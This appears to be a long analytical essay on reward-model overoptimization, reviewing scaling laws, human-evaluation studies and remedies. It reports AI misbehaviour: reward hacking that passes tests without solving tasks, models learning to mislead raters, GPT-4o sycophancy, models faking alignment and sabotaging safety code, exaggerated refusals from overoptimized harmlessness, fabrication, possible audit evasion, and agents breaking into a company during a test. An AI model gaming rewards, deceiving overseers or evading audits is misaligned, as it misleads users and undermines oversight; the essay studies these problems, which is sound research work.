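The formula can also predict impossible values when it is applied directly to win rates. Suppose that quality peaks at 10 nats, the typical figure that OpenAI gave for such tasks, and that optimization up to that point raises the win rate from 40% to 60%. At 250 nats, five times the distance of the peak, the formula gives a gain of about minus three times the maximum, which would make the win rate −21%. Converting win rates into reward differences with the Bradley-Terry formula avoids this problem. On that scale the peak gain is 0.81, and the predicted win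 rate at 250 nats is about 5%. Researchers who fit α and β to human preferences over long distances should therefore convert the win rates first.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats, using three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality, as judged by labelers, peaked sooner and much lower when optimizing for ROUGE than for any of the reward models. This is what we would expect if a worse proxy has a smaller α or a larger β. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the initial policy, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

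Stiennon and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies to be of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, even though the PPO policies had moved further in KL divergence. This finding anticipates Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods.

Human judgments may also become noisier as optimization proceeds. When labelers compared two summaries from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, they agreed 71% of the time. When both summaries came from the optimized model of the same size, they agreed 60% of the time, with a standard error of about 6 points. This may be because an optimized policy's summaries resemble each other more, which makes the choice harder.

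After the overoptimized policies, the project trained its next reward model on a larger dataset that included more than 8,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries from policies 9.4 and 19.0 nats from their starting point. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against this new proxy ended 18.0 nats from its starting point, and labelers preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. So a policy can move that far and still produce summaries people like, if its reward model was trained on text from policies at similar distances.

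### Anthropic's straight line

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a simpler relation in dialogue models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained at Anthropic. Reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL, or d, for much of training. This reward is the proxy's own score, so the result does not show how human approval changes with d. It agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy reward is nearly linear in d.

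Bai and colleagues explain that, for small changes to the policy, d grows in proportion to the change. Average reward should as well, because the initial policy has not been optimized for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak of reward. The same argument should apply to gold reward near the starting point, which is another reason to distrust the logarithmic formula's infinite slope there. Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward for a given KL divergence. The bound σ√(2K), which holds for normally distributed rewards, has the form they guessed, though a measured line can lie well below it.

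To look for overoptimization without paying for more labels, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy with one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues caution that this test is inconclusive, because two models trained on the same kind of data may make the same mistakes. If both overrate long answers, for example, their scores will agree while the answers get worse.

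Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers converse with two versions of a model at once and choose the better response at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. A lead of 174 points corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward difference of 1. The models' scores improved considerably during training, but by much less than the proxy predicted.

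Overoptimization explained only part of that shortfall. During training, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had produced. In the human tests, the models under comparison also wrote every earlier turn, so the conversations were different. When the researchers applied the proxy to the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Preferences may also not add up, so that if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A need not beat C by 4. A researcher who attributed the whole gap between proxy and human scores to a failure of the proxy would overestimate β.

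Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected human Elo scores for best-of-n at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and helpfulness rose throughout. Under the standard formula, these points lie at distances (square roots of the KL divergence) of 0, 0.80, 1.35 and 1.78. Bai and colleagues give the divergence at n = 64 as log 64, or about 4.2 nats, but this omits the (n−1)/n term, which lowers it to 3.2. The first point is zero by definition, so only three remain to determine two coefficients, and none of them lies beyond a peak. The rise is consistent with both the best-of-n formula and a straight line.

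One failure in the same project shows that a policy at a single distance from its starting point can be overoptimized in one respect and underoptimized in another. At an earlier stage, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well on harmlessness. Harmlessness scores had risen into the upper tail of the scores on the reward model's training data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness probably too little. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

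They also have human evidence that retraining the reward model on fresh data helps. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the original dataset, while the second's came in equal parts from that dataset, best-of-n policies and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports the direction of Gao and colleagues' prediction about repeated retraining but does not test its size, because the experiment compares two datasets rather than different numbers of rounds of retraining.

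### Approval and correctness

Human ratings are an imperfect measure of correctness when raters cannot easily check the answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separated human approval from correctness using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem (34 on average).

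The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried a learned reward model specific to the task and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This proxy's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one human's verdicts and another's (0.63).

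Next, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. For 250 questions per dataset, the judges assessed output from before and after training without knowing which was which, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Share of human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
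|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first setting, the judges did worse than chance. In one programming example, the initial model's program was clearly organized and passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but it failed the first test that a judge wrote. The trained model's program was harder to read and passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, yet it passed every test the judges thought of.

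The choice of gold score can hide overoptimization. If the judges' approval had been the gold score, the results would have shown only improvement. But the study compares only two points, before and after training, and its main results give no KL divergence for either, so it cannot show where the trained models lay on an overoptimization curve or whether correctness rose at first and fell later.

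The numbers are also disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the question-answering task, the code cut the passages so short that, by their count, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. A model can still learn to sound convincing from such examples, though it can hardly learn to answer correctly. When they reran the setting that used the general reward model, with a newer base model and a few smaller fixes, they no longer saw reward hacking. After they also corrected the main bugs, training appeared to improve correctness greatly.

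Wen and colleagues had tried to rule out a faulty implementation by training models directly on correctness. Correctness then improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This shows that the training code could improve a model when the reward was accurate, but it does not answer the objection that the learned rewards were unrealistic. The critics reran only one of the three settings, so the other two results have not failed a replication, but the measurements are too weak to rely on any of the percentages in the table. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, and the critics add in the LessWrong version of their critique that they do not question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

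### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

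*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces part of the company's first explanation of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models' behaviour, and it said that in this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback, without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the later account, OpenAI added that the update had introduced an extra reward based on these ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

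The episode resembles overoptimization. A thumbs-up is evidence that a user liked one response, and it probably tracks quality fairly well among ordinary responses, but a model trained to earn more of them can do so by being agreeable. OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem in time. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that something about its behaviour was off. The trial was not an independent check on the ratings, because both recorded what users liked at the moment of use. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy.

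OpenAI did not publish KL divergences, proxy scores or gold scores for successive versions, so the case cannot test either formula. It may not be a case of going too far along a single curve, because the update changed the mixture of rewards, and α and β are specific to a particular proxy. The published account is consistent with quality rising and then falling under the new mixture, in which case stopping earlier would have helped. It is also consistent with the new mixture making the model worse from the first step, in which case only a different reward would have helped.

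### Reward hacking in production training

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studies what happens when a model learns to cheat on the kind of programming tasks the company uses to train its models. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible exploits, either in synthetic documents or in its instructions, then trained it on production tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to obtain the reward without solving the tasks, such as by making a program exit in a way that the testing software recorded as success.

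The model also behaved worse on tests unrelated to earning that reward. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Further training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned the exploits.

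This last result shows that two models can exploit the same flawed reward but behave very differently elsewhere, depending on how the training prompts described the exploit. A developer could not tell the two apart from the proxy reward, or even from the amount of cheating. It is unknown whether KL divergence would distinguish them, because the study relates misbehaviour to the onset of cheating, not to KL distance. The study had a proxy score and independent tests, but no curve for fitting α and β. The researchers also deliberately gave the models knowledge of the exploits, so the experiment does not indicate how often production training goes wrong by itself.

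In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in an August report that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the test was scored. This finding includes no measurements that could be used to check a scaling law.

### What a test on people would require

None of the human studies above fitted α and β to human judgments. The table shows which measurements each case provides.

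| Case | Distance | Proxy score | Independent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO | Yes | Yes | Labelers' preferences |
| Bai and colleagues, training curves | Yes | Yes | A second reward model, trained on similar data |
| Bai and colleagues, best-of-n | Follows from n | Used for selection | Crowdworkers' preferences at four values of n |
| Wen and colleagues | Not in the main results | Used for training | Correctness, before and after training |
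| GPT-4o update | Not published | Not published | None that stopped the release |
| Anthropic's production tasks | Not in the main results | Yes | Separate tests of misbehaviour |

Cost explains part of the gap. Around the peak, the two fitted curves may differ by no more than about 5% of the peak gain, or one percentage point if training raises a win rate from 50% to 70%. Measuring each win rate with a standard error of half a point would take about 10,000 comparisons per policy, and six policies would take nearly as many as the whole dataset Stiennon and colleagues published. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 per verdict on a question, so at their rates evaluating one policy would cost $15,000 to $30,000.

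A test of long-range prediction would be much cheaper. If earlier measurements have established the peak's location and height, the best-of-n formula predicts that none of the gain remains at four times the peak's KL divergence, while the reinforcement-learning formula predicts that 61% remains. For the same rise of 20 points, the predictions differ by about 12 points, and 500 comparisons would give a standard error of about 2 points. Those comparisons would cost at most $1,500 at the same rates. The researcher would have to train a policy well past the point where people stop liking its answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020.

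## What an average gold score leaves out

Until someone runs such a test, the formulas describe the average score a gold model gives a policy on prompts an experimenter chose. A policy can score well on average and still fail people in several ways.

### The gold model's own mistakes

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a gold reward as one that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences. No experimenter has one, so experiments give the role of gold to another model, which has faults of its own. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimized a policy against each of several reward models and used each model in turn as gold for the others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold for its smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for its larger ones, because the gold model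 has to be more capable than the proxy.

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. In the online discussion, Leo Gao, posting as leogao, lists three gaps between a reward model and what people want:

- The reward model is less reliable on responses unlike its training data.
- It captures even the training data imperfectly.
- The data may not reflect what people want, because raters choose what looks good to them.

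The 2022 experiments measure the effects of the first two. The researchers think the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of specifying an objective that matches human intent.

The graph also omits errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. In the toy model where longer answers are better up to a point, suppose people's approval at distance d is d(1 − 0.2d), which peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. If the gold model has learned only half of people's dislike of very long answers, the measured curve is d(1 − 0.1d), which peaks at d = 5. A developer who stopped at the measured peak would record a gain of 2.5 standard deviations, while people would find the answers no better than the initial policy's. The fitted β measures only the part of the proxy's error that the gold model doesn't share. Gao and colleagues warn that reward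 models may be substantially correlated.

The creative-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* show how much results can depend on the judge. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It usually favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. But when a different and larger model compared the best outputs in two settings, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one of those settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line, and a score given to one story at a time cannot penalize repetition across stories. The paper also suggests that the gold model and the answer-only judges may favour similar stories because they come from the same model family, but it does not test this.

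The obvious remedy is to add judges from other model families. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Its gold reward was the average of two open reward models built on Qwen and Llama, the same families as the policies and proxies. Two judges from the unrelated Gemma family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of 444 test pairs.

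That agreement became a less reliable guide once the gold reward influenced training. In one experiment, the researchers audited a random 2% of training responses, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and adding a large penalty when the proxy had overrated the response by too much. Judged by the gold reward alone, the audits appeared to work well, since the share of the proxy gain not matched by the gold reward fell from 41% to 20%. But the rate at which judges preferred the trained policy to the initial one barely changed, from 66.6% to 67.2%.

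Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the lower of two proxies' scores, a method much like the one Coste and colleagues had used to prevent the best-of-n decline. It reduced the win rate according to the judges to 61.4%, lower than with no remedy. The experiments differ too much for their results to contradict each other directly, but a remedy that does well on a gold reward needs checking against another measure.

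### Rare failures inside a good average

The mean gold score over many prompts can change smoothly even when the scores on individual prompts do not. For the riddle about something full of holes that still holds water, the gold score dropped by 0.64 standard deviations when n rose from 10 to 30. If 1,000 prompts had independent swings of that size, their average would move by only about 0.02. The average can therefore rise steadily while the scores on many prompts fall.

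Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose one policy scores 1.0 on every prompt, while another scores 1.5 on 99% of prompts and −48.5 on the remaining 1%. Both average 1.0, so they would appear at the same height on an overoptimization graph. But the second policy would be much worse if the 1% were cases in which it helped someone poison a water supply.

A gold model's score might not reflect how bad the disaster is. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a response that scores 10 points lower than another a 0.005% chance of winning the comparison. At that gap the training loss is almost zero, so training barely lowers the score further, and nothing in the process makes a catastrophe score fifty times worse than a clumsy answer. If the gold model scored the disasters at −5 instead of −48.5, the uneven policy would average about 1.44 and look clearly better than the even one.

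| Policy | Mean | Mean of the worst 5% of prompts | Mean of the worst 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uneven, disasters scored −48.5 | 1.0 | −8.5 | −48.5 |
| Uneven, disasters scored −5 | 1.44 | 0.2 | −5 |
| Uneven, disasters unnoticed and scored 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last two columns show conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. CVaR reveals the uneven policy even when the gold model understates the damage tenfold, but not when its scores leave out the damage entirely. In RLHF, researchers usually apply CVaR to responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximizes the average reward of the worst responses instead of all responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this approach avoided toxic text better than standard RLHF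 did, although the text became somewhat less predictable to a language model.

Training on the tail requires examples from it, which can be hard to get. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning usually samples from the policy itself, which may seldom produce a bad response. The policy then gets little training signal against its rarest failures. The paper proposes a method that samples low-reward responses more often.

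Testing has the same problem. If a policy fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million conversations would produce about a hundred failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses outputs that are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks the event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. For example, six stages with a probability of 1/10 each give an overall probability of one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each stage.

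An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), tested methods that search for inputs likely to trigger a rare output, then correct the probability estimate for that selection. In one small model, the best method had an average estimation loss of 2.2, compared with 6.5 for a constant guess.

One can also forecast the worst case from a modest sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest risk posed by any query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. It relied on extreme-value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples tend to follow a few standard patterns. For queries seeking help with misuse, the average error was 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a fitted log-normal distribution. If the logarithms are natural, 1.67 means a typical error of about a factor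 of five. A developer could still use such a crude forecast to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula for the same purpose. If a fraction F of queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 queries and 99% for 5,000. The researchers tested such forecasts by using risks estimated on 30% of 7,725 queries to predict those of the rest.

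These forecasts are also coarse-grained, since they use only the distribution of risk across queries, not what the queries are about. Aggregate statistics can therefore describe rare failures if they summarize the tail, rather than only the mean as the 2022 formulas do, and if future queries resemble the tested ones.

### Equal distance, different policies

Distance behaved like a state variable when Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, but not when they compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

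KL divergence measures how much probabilities change and ignores what the change does. Consider two changes to a policy:

- **A targeted change.** On one prompt in 10,000, the new policy always gives a harmful response that the initial policy gave once in a million tries. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0014 nats, so d is 0.037.
- **An irrelevant change.** In every response, there are twenty places where the initial policy chose evenly between two interchangeable words. The new policy always uses the first. The divergence is 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, so d is 3.7.

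The irrelevant change moves the policy a hundred times as far as the harmful one, so a developer who judged risk by distance would worry about the wrong policy.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score, which the optimizer directly raises, as an alternative horizontal axis. It is better for comparing the two methods, but it fails in the KL-penalty experiment, where distance worked. Those runs had different proxy scores at the same gold reward, so runs with equal proxy scores would generally have different gold rewards. Proxy scores also have no common unit, so a score of 2 from one reward model may not mean the same as a 2 from another.

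For other outcomes, KL divergence does behave like a state variable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that when a model learns a new task, its KL divergence from the original model, measured on that task, determines how much earlier knowledge it forgets. This held for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because, among the policies that solve the task, it tends to find one with a small divergence. Perhaps forgetting depends mainly on the size of the change to the policy, whereas gold reward also depends on the direction of that change.

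### Chi-squared divergence

Several recent papers replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which reacts more strongly to rare responses that become common:

χ²(π ‖ π_init) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y)/π_init(y), minus 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A response that becomes a million times more likely contributes about 14 to the KL average but a million to the chi-squared average. For best-of-n without ties, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2.

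| Change to the policy | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 |
| Harmful response on one prompt in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 100 |
| Twenty fixed word choices | 13.9 | about 1 million |

The harmful change is far smaller than best-of-2 sampling when measured by KL divergence, but comparable to best-of-200 when measured by chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence fixes only half the problem, though, because it makes the irrelevant change look even more alarming than KL divergence does.

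Its advantage is that it limits how badly a proxy can mislead. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the initial policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then guarantees that the proxy's average error on the new policy's responses is at most

ε√(1 + χ²).

The limit is 1.15ε for best-of-2 and about 10ε for the targeted change. KL divergence and ε together give no such limit, because an enormous error on a rare enough response hardly affects either. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses this square root to bound reward-model error in deployment, and separates the effect of new prompts, for which an overoptimization graph has no axis, from that of new responses.

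For best-of-n, the limit grows roughly as ε√(n/2), and the damage can grow at the same rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17ε√n. Typical reward models may do much better.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) goes further and proves that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. The idea is easiest to see for single responses. Rescale the proxy and true rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy, and let r be their correlation. The part of the true reward that the proxy does not predict has variance 1 − r², so moving the policy can lower its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Hence

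true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √((1 − r²)χ²).

With a correlation of r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.14 standard deviations. This lower bound shrinks as n rises further and disappears at n = 10. The measured curves also rise and then fall, but the bound does so at much smaller n because it holds even for the worst proxy with that correlation.

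The paper also tested the idea on agents in simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. Penalizing changes in how often an agent reached each situation and took each action there gave a higher true reward in every simulation than penalizing changes in its action probabilities alone. Results also depended less on penalty strength with chi-squared penalties than with KL penalties, and were often better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by optimizing the policy for the worst case.

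*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward in a way that suggests what data to collect. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the loss is at most

(C/2λ) × (variance of the reward's error),

where researchers measure the variance on a sample of their choice. C is the largest factor by which training on the imperfect reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two makes a response more likely than it is in that sample. A developer can therefore reduce C by checking the reward on the kinds of response that training is likely to favour.

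All these results are bounds on how bad things could get. The 2022 formulas instead predict the gold reward of an actual run, without bounding the worst case.

### Policies that manipulate the evaluator

Gao and colleagues warn that the scaling laws may break down once models are capable of adversarial Goodhart strategies, and they advise caution in extrapolating them. They assumed that models were too weak for such strategies, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests that this assumption no longer holds.

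The fitted coefficients reflect the errors that ordinary search finds. A policy that could predict how an evaluator would react might find the responses the evaluator overrates most after moving only a short distance from the initial policy. The gold reward could then fall much earlier than the formula predicts, and perhaps abruptly, but the developer would see it fall. If the policy could also recognize the gold model's test and behave well only there, the measured curve would stay smooth and the developer would learn nothing from it about behaviour elsewhere.

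Wang and colleagues looked for an early form of evasion with a method economists use to detect tax avoidance. They audited a training response whenever the main proxy's score exceeded a second proxy's by more than a fixed threshold. If the policy learned to avoid audits, unusually many responses should have fallen just below the threshold. They found 3.7% more responses there than expected, compared with 0.1% more when audits were random. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the difference could be due to chance.

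Even a clear result would not have shown that the policy understood the audits, because responses just below the threshold received more reward than those just above it, and reinforcement learning favours responses that receive more reward. The policy also did not avoid audits overall, since the share of audited responses rose from a planned 5% to 8.2%. A search through pairs of responses with very different proxy scores found no text addressed to the grader.

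Random audits give a policy no threshold to optimize toward. They also worked better when they were frequent and carried small penalties. With the same expected penalty, auditing 20% of responses gave a judges' win rate of 71.4%, compared with 67.2% for auditing 2% with penalties ten times as large. This defence still depends on a gold standard that the policy cannot exploit.

### What the policy has learned to pursue

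Two policies can exploit their proxies to almost the same extent while learning opposite habits. Wang and colleagues trained policies against two proxies, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model. Both proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons and were 79.8% accurate on held-out ones. For the Qwen policies, 41% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward with one proxy, and 43% with the other.

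The researchers then asked the policies 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, initial | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
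| Llama, initial | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, so policies trained against it answered nearly everything and made things up. Policies trained against the Llama proxy explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it, because that proxy rewarded displays of diligence. The average gold reward rose and then levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. A developer looking only at that average could not have known that one policy had almost stopped answering factual questions.

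The gold reward did respond to correctness. On the factual questions, it scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than answers that did not. The average did not reflect much of the change because the ordinary test prompts rarely contained false premises or questions without an answer. Different prompts might have fixed this problem, but better judges would not have.

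Even the probes measure only how a policy tends to behave, which doesn't establish what its goals are. A policy that tries to help people and one that tries to win their approval could give the same answers to every test prompt, and so have the same gold reward and the same distance from the initial policy. They might still behave differently when a user would welcome a false answer that no one could check. Leogao similarly points out that keeping the learned reward simple won't prevent overoptimization if the simplest rule that fits the training data is a bad one. One of Leogao's examples is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal.

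Researchers can look for such differences by testing models in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Wang and colleagues needed only 300 questions to probe for fabrication, but they had to suspect it before they could write the questions.

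## Arguments over whether coarse-grained theory is silent on alignment

Researchers have debated in papers, talks and online discussions whether theories of averages can help with alignment, though they are not all arguing about the same claim. They have mostly not discussed the overoptimization curve, a law about an average that developers can use to decide when to stop training. Those who think such theories can help could cite it. Skeptics could cite the policies of Wang and colleagues, which exploited their proxies to almost the same extent but picked up opposite habits.

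### What learning mechanics is supposed to deliver

Simon and colleagues want a theory that accurately predicts the aggregate statistics of training in the average case, and they prioritize this over rigorous worst-case bounds. They argue that such a theory would help with safety, first because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also hope it would give mechanistic interpretability a firmer basis. Researchers in that field study a trained network's internals to work out which algorithms it has learned, and they often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A theory of training might show when such assumptions hold.

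One of the best-understood laws in their collection concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction around the current weights. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. Once s exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot by more each time. In experiments that use the whole dataset at every step, sharpness typically rises during training and then hovers near 2/η. Theorists can explain why it stays there instead of continuing to rise, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks. They can calculate the height of the plateau before anyone measures it, but nobody can do the same for β.

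Sharpness has no obvious bearing on alignment, and neither do the other laws in the collection. These include power laws for test loss, a regular geometric arrangement that classifiers' internal representations settle into, and quantities that gradient descent approximately conserves. The paper does not discuss reward models or Goodhart's law, or cite Gao and colleagues. It mentions reinforcement learning as a topic that solvable models might one day cover.

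The omission may be accidental, but RLHF also fits the framework awkwardly. Simon and colleagues characterize a learning system by its architecture, dataset, objective and update rule. A policy trained with PPO writes the responses it learns from, so its training data change as the policy changes. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on how data shape what models learn, argues that any foundational theory will have to account for this loop.

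### Low-level is not the same as coarse-grained

Simon and colleagues reply to several kinds of sceptic. They argue that theories of separate parts, such as how to set the learning rate, are already useful without a theory of the whole, even though some sceptics think language models are too complicated for theory. Other sceptics expect AI systems to work out the theory themselves. Simon and colleagues reply that people will still need to oversee those systems, and that a theory people can follow would help them do so.

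The most relevant sceptics here think that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, and that theories of training are too low-level to capture it. Simon and colleagues largely accept this premise. They divide the study of deep learning into a physics (learning mechanics), a biology (mechanistic interpretability) and a psychology (the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals). Learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology, and mechanistic interpretability connects the two. They concede that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own", but expect it to help with goals indirectly by supporting the levels above, much as physics supports biology.

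This concession does not apply to the overoptimization curve. A measure can be coarse-grained at any level, because its level depends on what it measures and its coarseness on how much it averages. Physicists average over molecules, for example, and pollsters average over voters. Sharpness summarizes the loss around a network's weights, but gold reward summarizes the quality of what a policy writes, so the curve belongs to psychology in this scheme. Calling the curve too low-level would therefore be unfair, though one can object that it averages together responses that should be kept separate.

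The distinction also makes the curve a weaker argument for learning mechanics. If a law about average behaviour proves useful for alignment, that supports measuring behaviour and looking for regularities in it, but it is much weaker evidence that a theory of weights and gradients will be useful too.

### Auditing a particular network

Lawrence Chan's *Quick Paper Review* finds the case that some theory of deep learning will exist stronger than the case that it will be useful or broad. Chan says researchers in learning mechanics have mostly explained things already known. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as networks grow, and Chan thinks people could have found those by experiment or with toy models. Engineers have told Chan that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with large language models.

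The more fundamental criticism is that learning mechanics was never meant to uncover the algorithms a particular network has learned. Chan sees "no hope" that it will do so, let alone serve as a rigorous auditing tool. An auditor needs to know whether a particular model will sabotage its tests, and the theory describes only how models of that size behave on average.

A commenter on the review draws the same contrast with examples from physics. Almost any large collection of molecules will behave like a gas under the right conditions, but the load at which a piece of metal breaks can depend sensitively on the flaws in that piece. The commenter suspects that the properties of neural networks lie on a spectrum between these extremes.

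Overoptimization resembles gas behaviour in some ways and fracture in others. The rise and fall recurs across models, labels and optimizers, as gas behaviour recurs across substances. But among Coste and colleagues' five matching proxies, the random seed determined which ones led to overoptimization under best-of-n. That dependence on the seed looks more like fracture.

Even fracture has its coarse-grained laws, though. Engineers often describe brittle materials with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a piece breaks under stress S is

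1 − exp(−(S/S₀)^m).

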